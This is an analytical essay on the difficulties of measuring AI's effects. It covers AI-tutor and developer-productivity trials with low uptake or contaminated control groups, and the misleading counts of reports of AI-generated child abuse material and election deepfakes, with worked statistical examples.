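The drawback of an intention-to-treat effect is that non-users dilute it. If access to the tutor changes grades only when a student uses it, then

intention-to-treat effect = share who use the tutor × average effect on those who use it

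For sections of the same course, this gives −4.12 / 0.1463 ≈ −28 points per user, though the share of users is for the whole trial and may differ in these sections. A typical user who would otherwise have scored 85 would have scored 57. If students with only one session lost nothing, the rest must have lost about 47 points each. Even the smaller estimate for all courses implies a loss of about 20 points per user.

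A trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, gives much more believable figures. According to *One Click Away* (2026), the trial took place in 18 Tennessee middle schools, during existing mathematics sessions in the school day. Over a school year, students assigned to use Khan Academy with the tutor gained between 0.06 and 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics. Students who took part actively all year would have gained an estimated 0.14.

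Occasionally asking a chatbot questions could not plausibly cause a loss of 28 points. Either access to the tutor affected students who never used it, or much of the estimated effect is noise.

The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, favours the first explanation. In Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), she suggests that offering the tutor may have signalled that AI was acceptable and so led students to use other AI tools. This is possible, but the effect would have to be very large, and many students were presumably using ChatGPT already. If one in five began to rely on it because of the signal, each would have to lose about 21 points to produce the whole difference.

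Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that readers could reasonably dismiss the result, because one would expect an effect close to zero with so few users. The trial barely tested tutoring. Bartanen says that most courses had almost no use, and that only two instructors ended the term with the tutor set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it. Liu and colleagues found that 73.8% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

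Noise could explain a large part of the effect because the trial randomised instructors, not students. Suppose that instructors' average grades differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, even when they teach similar students. With 15 instructors in each group, the difference between the groups would then have a standard deviation of

5 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 1.8 points

from chance differences between instructors alone. Anyone who treated the 2,379 students as independent would get a figure of about 0.4 and be far too confident. The same-course comparison has fewer instructors still, and common significance tests tend to be overconfident when the number is this small.

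Using final grades makes the problem worse, because instructors knew which group they were in and presumably graded their own students. An external exam with anonymous marking would have removed differences in how strictly instructors graded.

The trial also found that recorded participation on the course websites (which includes discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments) fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues worry that AI is displacing other learning activities. But Playtech reports no significant difference in the share of assignments that students handed in or in how often they met deadlines. Participation may have fallen because the instructors with the tutor set fewer online activities, either by chance or because they had the tutor.

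Users of the tutor were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructor fewer questions. The comparison was not randomised, so it can't show that the tutor was the reason.

The trial gives good reason not to expect that offering this tutor to every student would raise grades, but it is poor evidence that using the tutor lowers them. Bartanen and Rice both accept that most students with access ignored it. To measure the tutor's effect on its users, researchers would need many more students to use it.

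Low use makes an effect much harder to detect. If the tutor changed users' grades by 0.2 standard deviations, and only 15% of students used it, the intention-to-treat effect would be 0.03 standard deviations. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the share of students who use the tutor, so the trial would need about 1 / 0.15² ≈ 44 times as many students as one in which everyone used it. Low use is a common problem in education. *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (Meltzer, 2026) reports on another study in which most students would not use the AI platform, and the researchers do not know why.

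### Developers who would not work without AI

Studies of software developers have the opposite problem, because many developers now use AI so much that researchers struggle to find a control group. METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, took place before this became a serious obstacle. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on large software projects that they knew well, and METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. METR could therefore compare each developer's work with and without AI, and it avoided the fixed order that weakened the study of novices answering biology questions.

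Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

A survey of these developers would therefore have got the direction of the effect wrong. The Stanford review that Education Week describes found a similar error among students, who can think they are learning more with AI when they are not. The slowdown itself is a much narrower finding, because it applies to a few experts working on familiar code with early-2025 tools that are now far out of date.

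METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it reported that the results were unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others.

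The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these figures probably understate how much AI helps.

Withholding tasks can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 25% on average. If the developer holds back three of the tasks on which AI would help, seven remain:

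| | All ten tasks | The seven submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI speeds up | 5 | 2 |
| Tasks that AI does not affect | 5 | 5 |
| Average time without AI | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Average time with AI | 75 minutes | 86 minutes |
| Time saved | 25% | 14% |

METR's random assignment would still give an unbiased estimate of 14% for the submitted tasks, but that estimate would not apply to the developer's ordinary work. Collecting more tasks would not help if developers kept withholding the same kind of task.

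Paying developers more to work without AI might persuade some to submit tasks they would otherwise hold back. Researchers could also prevent developers from holding tasks back by choosing the tasks themselves, but those tasks might not resemble the developers' own work, and some developers would still refuse to join.

### Control groups that use AI

People who agree to be in a control group may also use AI anyway. KIRO 7's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a ten-week trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. The researchers gave randomly chosen teachers an AI assistant customised to the national curriculum. Their students found lessons less enjoyable and interesting than the control group's students did. Average exam scores did not change, but they fell among students whose teachers had poorer results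 before the trial.

The control teachers were free to use other AI tools. If every tool has the same effect, the trial would measure only

(share of teachers using AI in the treatment group − share using AI in the control group) × effect of using AI

Suppose that 90% of the treatment group and 60% of the control group used AI, and that using it lowered students' motivation by 10 points. The difference in average motivation measured in the trial would be only 3 points.

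Whether this is a flaw depends on what someone wants to learn from the trial. A school deciding whether to buy this assistant should compare it with whatever its teachers already use, as the trial did. Somebody who wants to know whether AI in general makes teaching worse needs a control group that doesn't use AI. Researchers could divide the measured effect by the difference in AI use between the two groups, as with the Maryland tutor, but only if they know how much each group used.

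*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners who have experience of trials in biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and work. The practitioners described problems with rapidly changing AI systems, shifting baselines, control groups that have access to AI, and participants whose skill with AI varies and changes during a study. The paper sets out solutions they reported, but most of the available remedies have drawbacks.

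If a model changes halfway through a trial, the result is hard to interpret because nobody can tell which version produced the effect. Researchers can keep one version available throughout, but they may then publish an estimate for a model that few people still use. If they allow updates, they can record which version each participant used and check whether the effect changed. But comparing early participants with late ones is less reliable than comparing randomised groups, because the early and late participants may also differ in other ways.

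Contamination is easiest to prevent in a supervised room where researchers control the computers. That works for a two-hour task but not for a school term. In longer trials, researchers can ask both groups about all their AI use and, if participants agree, check the answers against software logs. They should not drop control participants who used AI, because those people may differ from the rest. The Active Site laboratory trial rightly kept such participants in its main analysis.

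When the effect of AI depends on users' skill, a trial's average result may not hold for a population with a different mix of skills. If AI raises skilled users' scores by 20 points and does nothing for beginners, a trial in which half the participants are skilled would show an average effect of 10 points, but the average effect would be 2 points in a population where one person in ten is skilled. Researchers can measure skill before randomising and report the effect separately for each level. Training all participants beforehand reduces the differences, but the trial then measures what trained people can do, which may be more than ordinary users can do now but close to what they will be able to do in a year or two.

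Common reporting standards would make it easier to judge how far these problems affect a given trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which collected the conflicting meanings of "uplift", is one attempt at such standards. At a minimum, a reader needs to know which model versions participants used, how many people in each group used AI, how skilled they were and who declined to take part. With the first two, anyone can repeat the division that exposed the problem in the Maryland result.

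## Reports of AI-generated abuse material and election deepfakes: what counts can show

When researchers can't find a clean control group, they can still count the harms that people report. These counts are less direct evidence than they seem. Each report is supposed to describe something that happened, but the total also depends on who was looking, what they chose to report and how they labelled it.

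US companies that find child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Almost three quarters of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's scans of AI training data, and nearly all of those were false alarms. The 22-fold rise in reports from 2024 to 2025 therefore doesn't show that newly generated abuse images increased by the same factor.

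### How training data inflated the total

Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) revealed that Amazon's reports came from scanning public web material before training its models on it. The company reported anything that resembled known abuse images. Amazon (2026) later told the US Senate that it had made 1,098,047 such reports in 2025. After its staff checked them and confirmed 4,376 as abuse material, the company retracted the other 99.6%.

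Amazon had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little, and it scanned billions of files. Even with only 2 billion files, wrongly flagging 1 in 1,800 would produce about 1.1 million false alarms, far more than the number of real cases.

These reports counted as AI-related because companies ticked the CyberTipline form's single "Generative AI" checkbox. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains that companies may tick it because they found an AI-generated image, a user asking for one, or an old photograph in training data.

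In July 2025 The New York Times cited 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of that year and described an explosion of AI-produced material. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper added a correction the next day saying that the figure included attempts to create material, which still did not describe Amazon's reports.

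### The other 400,000 reports

NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the 2025 total:

| Type of report | Number (rounded down) |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
| Other abuse material found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to make it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
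| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | 133,000 |

Only the 7,000 reports in the third row, about 0.5% of the total, clearly involve people who made or had AI-generated material. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a figure of 182,000 for people possessing, generating or attempting to generate it. This appears to combine the third, fourth and fifth rows, so about 80% of that figure comes from the category without text prompts. The reports in that category may describe serious abuse, but the total doesn't show how many new images resulted.

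The rows other than Amazon's add up to about 330,000, leaving about 70,000 reports unaccounted for. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), NCMEC could not determine AI's role in more than 200,000 reports. If that figure is right, it would account for the difference.

The increase remains when Amazon is left out. Pfefferkorn reports that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. Depending on how many of those had the AI box ticked, reports from everyone else rose between sixfold and elevenfold in 2025. Her January 2026 conclusion that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-generated material therefore goes too far. But the count without Amazon doesn't establish that there was one, since other companies may also have started checking more uploads.

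The labels can also undercount AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000.

### The parts of a count

A count of reports is the product of several quantities, plus any false alarms:

reports = events × chance of detection × chance that somebody reports a detected event × chance that the report gets the relevant label + false alarms

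Suppose that people make 10,000 illegal AI images in each of two years. In the second year, companies scan more files, a new law encourages them to report, and staff get better at recognising AI images:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Images made | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that companies detect | 20% | 50% |
| Share of those that they report | 50% | 80% |
| Share of those that they label as AI | 20% | 50% |
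| Reports of AI images | 200 | 2,000 |

Reports rise tenfold although the number of images stays the same. If the number of images had halved, reports would still have risen fivefold.

A change in the law had a similarly large effect on another CyberTipline category. In 2024, Congress passed the REPORT Act, which requires companies to report suspected child sex trafficking. Online platforms' reports of it rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the increase to the new requirement and considers the higher figure more realistic. A rise in reports can therefore reflect better detection even when it doesn't show whether abuse is rising or falling.

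Counts can also fall for reasons unrelated to harm. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), Amazon now has people check suspected material from the public web before reporting it. Had Amazon done this in 2025, the AI-related total would have been about 400,000 instead of 1.5 million. A drop of a million reports in 2026 would therefore not mean that children had become safer.

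Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one event. Files showing the abuse of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years. Counting files measures how widely people share the images, but finding out how many people the images harm requires counting the children.

### Evidence of a real increase

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse material and gets it removed, has better evidence of a trend because its analysts assess each item. According to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, they recorded 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The IWF warns that these totals depend partly on where its analysts look, but this could explain the whole increase only if they had become about 265 times as likely to find any given video. Offenders also quickly adopted several open-source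 video models that developers released in 2025. The number of videos almost certainly rose a great deal, though perhaps not 265-fold.

The trend in still images is less steady. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 images for 2025, and the organisation's two-year total implies roughly 7,000 for 2024. The number rose to 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Comparing 2026 with 2025 exaggerates the longer trend because 2025 was a low year. IWF analysts suggest that some offenders may have switched from images to videos that year. But if the pace of early 2026 continued, the full-year total would be well above even that of 2024.

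Children's own reports have also increased. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these fakes may not involve AI. More children may also have learned that they could report such images.

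Surveys don't depend on companies detecting the material. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year, based on nationally representative surveys of about 1,000 children per country. NCMEC counts just over 275 identified victims of AI-generated material in 2024 and 2025. The two figures cover different countries and use different definitions, but the gap suggests that investigators identify only a small fraction of victims.

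Showing a trend takes repeated surveys, and those in the United States don't show a steep rise. In 2024, 15% of high-school students told the Center for Democracy and Technology that they had heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school, according to Marketplace's *Illicit sexually explicit deepfakes are becoming a problem in schools* (2024). Common Sense Media (2026) gives the 2025 figure as 12%. This need not contradict the IWF's findings, because offenders can make thousands of videos that no student hears about, and a whole school can hear about a single image.

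Surveys of victims are more relevant but usually too small to detect changes. Education Week's *Artificial Intelligence Data* (2026) reports that 4% of American teenagers told the child-safety organisation Thorn that somebody had made a deepfake nude of them. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) surveyed 657 teenagers, so 4% is about 26 people. Thorn would need to survey about 6,700 teenagers each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 5%. It recruited its respondents from an opt-in panel, and acknowledges that shame may stop some from disclosing what happened.

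### Election deepfakes

Before the 2024 elections, many people feared that deepfakes would mislead voters on a large scale. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of political uses of AI. It found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some campaigns, for instance, had used AI to improve their own material. Counting every case in the database therefore gives a total twice as large as counting only the deceptive ones.

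Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that people could have made similar deceptive content cheaply without AI. This is a good reason to doubt that AI was necessary, but it doesn't show that the same people would have made the content without it. The database also contains only cases that somebody noticed. A fake that circulated in private messages and fooled everyone who received it would probably be missing.

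Even a complete list would give only the number of deepfakes made, and the number seen and the effect on votes can be very different. Consider two invented elections:

| | Election A | Election B |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes made | 1,000 | 5 |
| People who saw one | 50,000 | 5 million |
| Share whose vote it changed | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Votes changed | 50 | 500 |

Election A has 200 times as many deepfakes as election B but a tenth of the effect on votes. Comparing the numbers of viewers correctly shows that B is the worse case but exaggerates the difference tenfold, perhaps because most viewers in B already agreed with the message. The share of votes changed is a causal effect, which researchers could estimate with experiments like those on AI persuasion.

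A count of incidents can leave out their scale and effects. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. A database would list this as one incident. To estimate its effect, researchers could compare turnout among people who received the call with turnout among similar people who did not.

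Deepfake technology can also do harm when nobody makes a deepfake, because false claims that a real image is fake are easier to believe once people know that convincing fakes exist. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had generated a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally. A count of deepfakes would not include such claims.

General collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news coverage. The number of incidents they record of a given kind may therefore rise when journalists become interested in it and fall when they lose interest, even if such incidents become more common.

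### Using reports as drug regulators do

Drug regulators have long worked with incomplete reports. Doctors, patients and companies send them suspected side effects, but the regulators often don't know how many people took the drug or how many would have fallen ill anyway. They therefore treat an unusual pattern as a signal to investigate. One common measure is

proportional reporting ratio = share of reports about this drug that mention the problem / share of reports about other drugs that mention it

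If 40 of 1,000 reports about a drug mention liver damage, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 for other drugs, the ratio is 4% / 1% = 4. This doesn't mean that the drug quadruples the risk. The ratio is useful because it stays at 4 if publicity doubles every kind of report about the drug, but it rises misleadingly to 7.7 if publicity doubles only the reports of liver damage. Amazon's scans would distort a similar ratio for AI, because they added false alarms to only one category.

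In 1999, 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants led US health officials to suspend RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine. A later case-control study, *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Murphy et al., 2001), found that the odds of an obstruction were about 22 times as high between 3 and 14 days after the first dose. This study provided the evidence that the vaccine was responsible, after the reports had given an early warning.

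Reports about AI can give the same kind of warning, and sometimes a few verified cases are enough to justify action. NCMEC has seen offenders fabricate a sexual image of a child who refused to send one, then use it for blackmail. IWF analysts have found companion sites that offer explicit chats with simulated child characters and also generate illegal images. Developers can test whether their models assist with such abuse without knowing how common it is.

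For trends, the way people detect and classify cases has to stay roughly the same. An organisation could rescan a fixed sample of sites each year with the same software and have people check the results. It could also estimate how much it misses by comparing its findings with those of a second organisation. If one finds 500 images, the other finds 400, and 100 are in both sets, the estimated total is

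500 × 400 / 100 = 2,000

This assumes the two searches are independent. In practice, both would probably find the most widely shared images, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

Testing whether a policy works also requires a comparison. The UK government is banning "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Publicity about the ban could encourage more victims to come forward, so reports might rise even if the ban succeeded. Large surveys would give a much better estimate of the ban's effect if they asked children the same questions before and after it, both in the UK and in similar countries without a ban.
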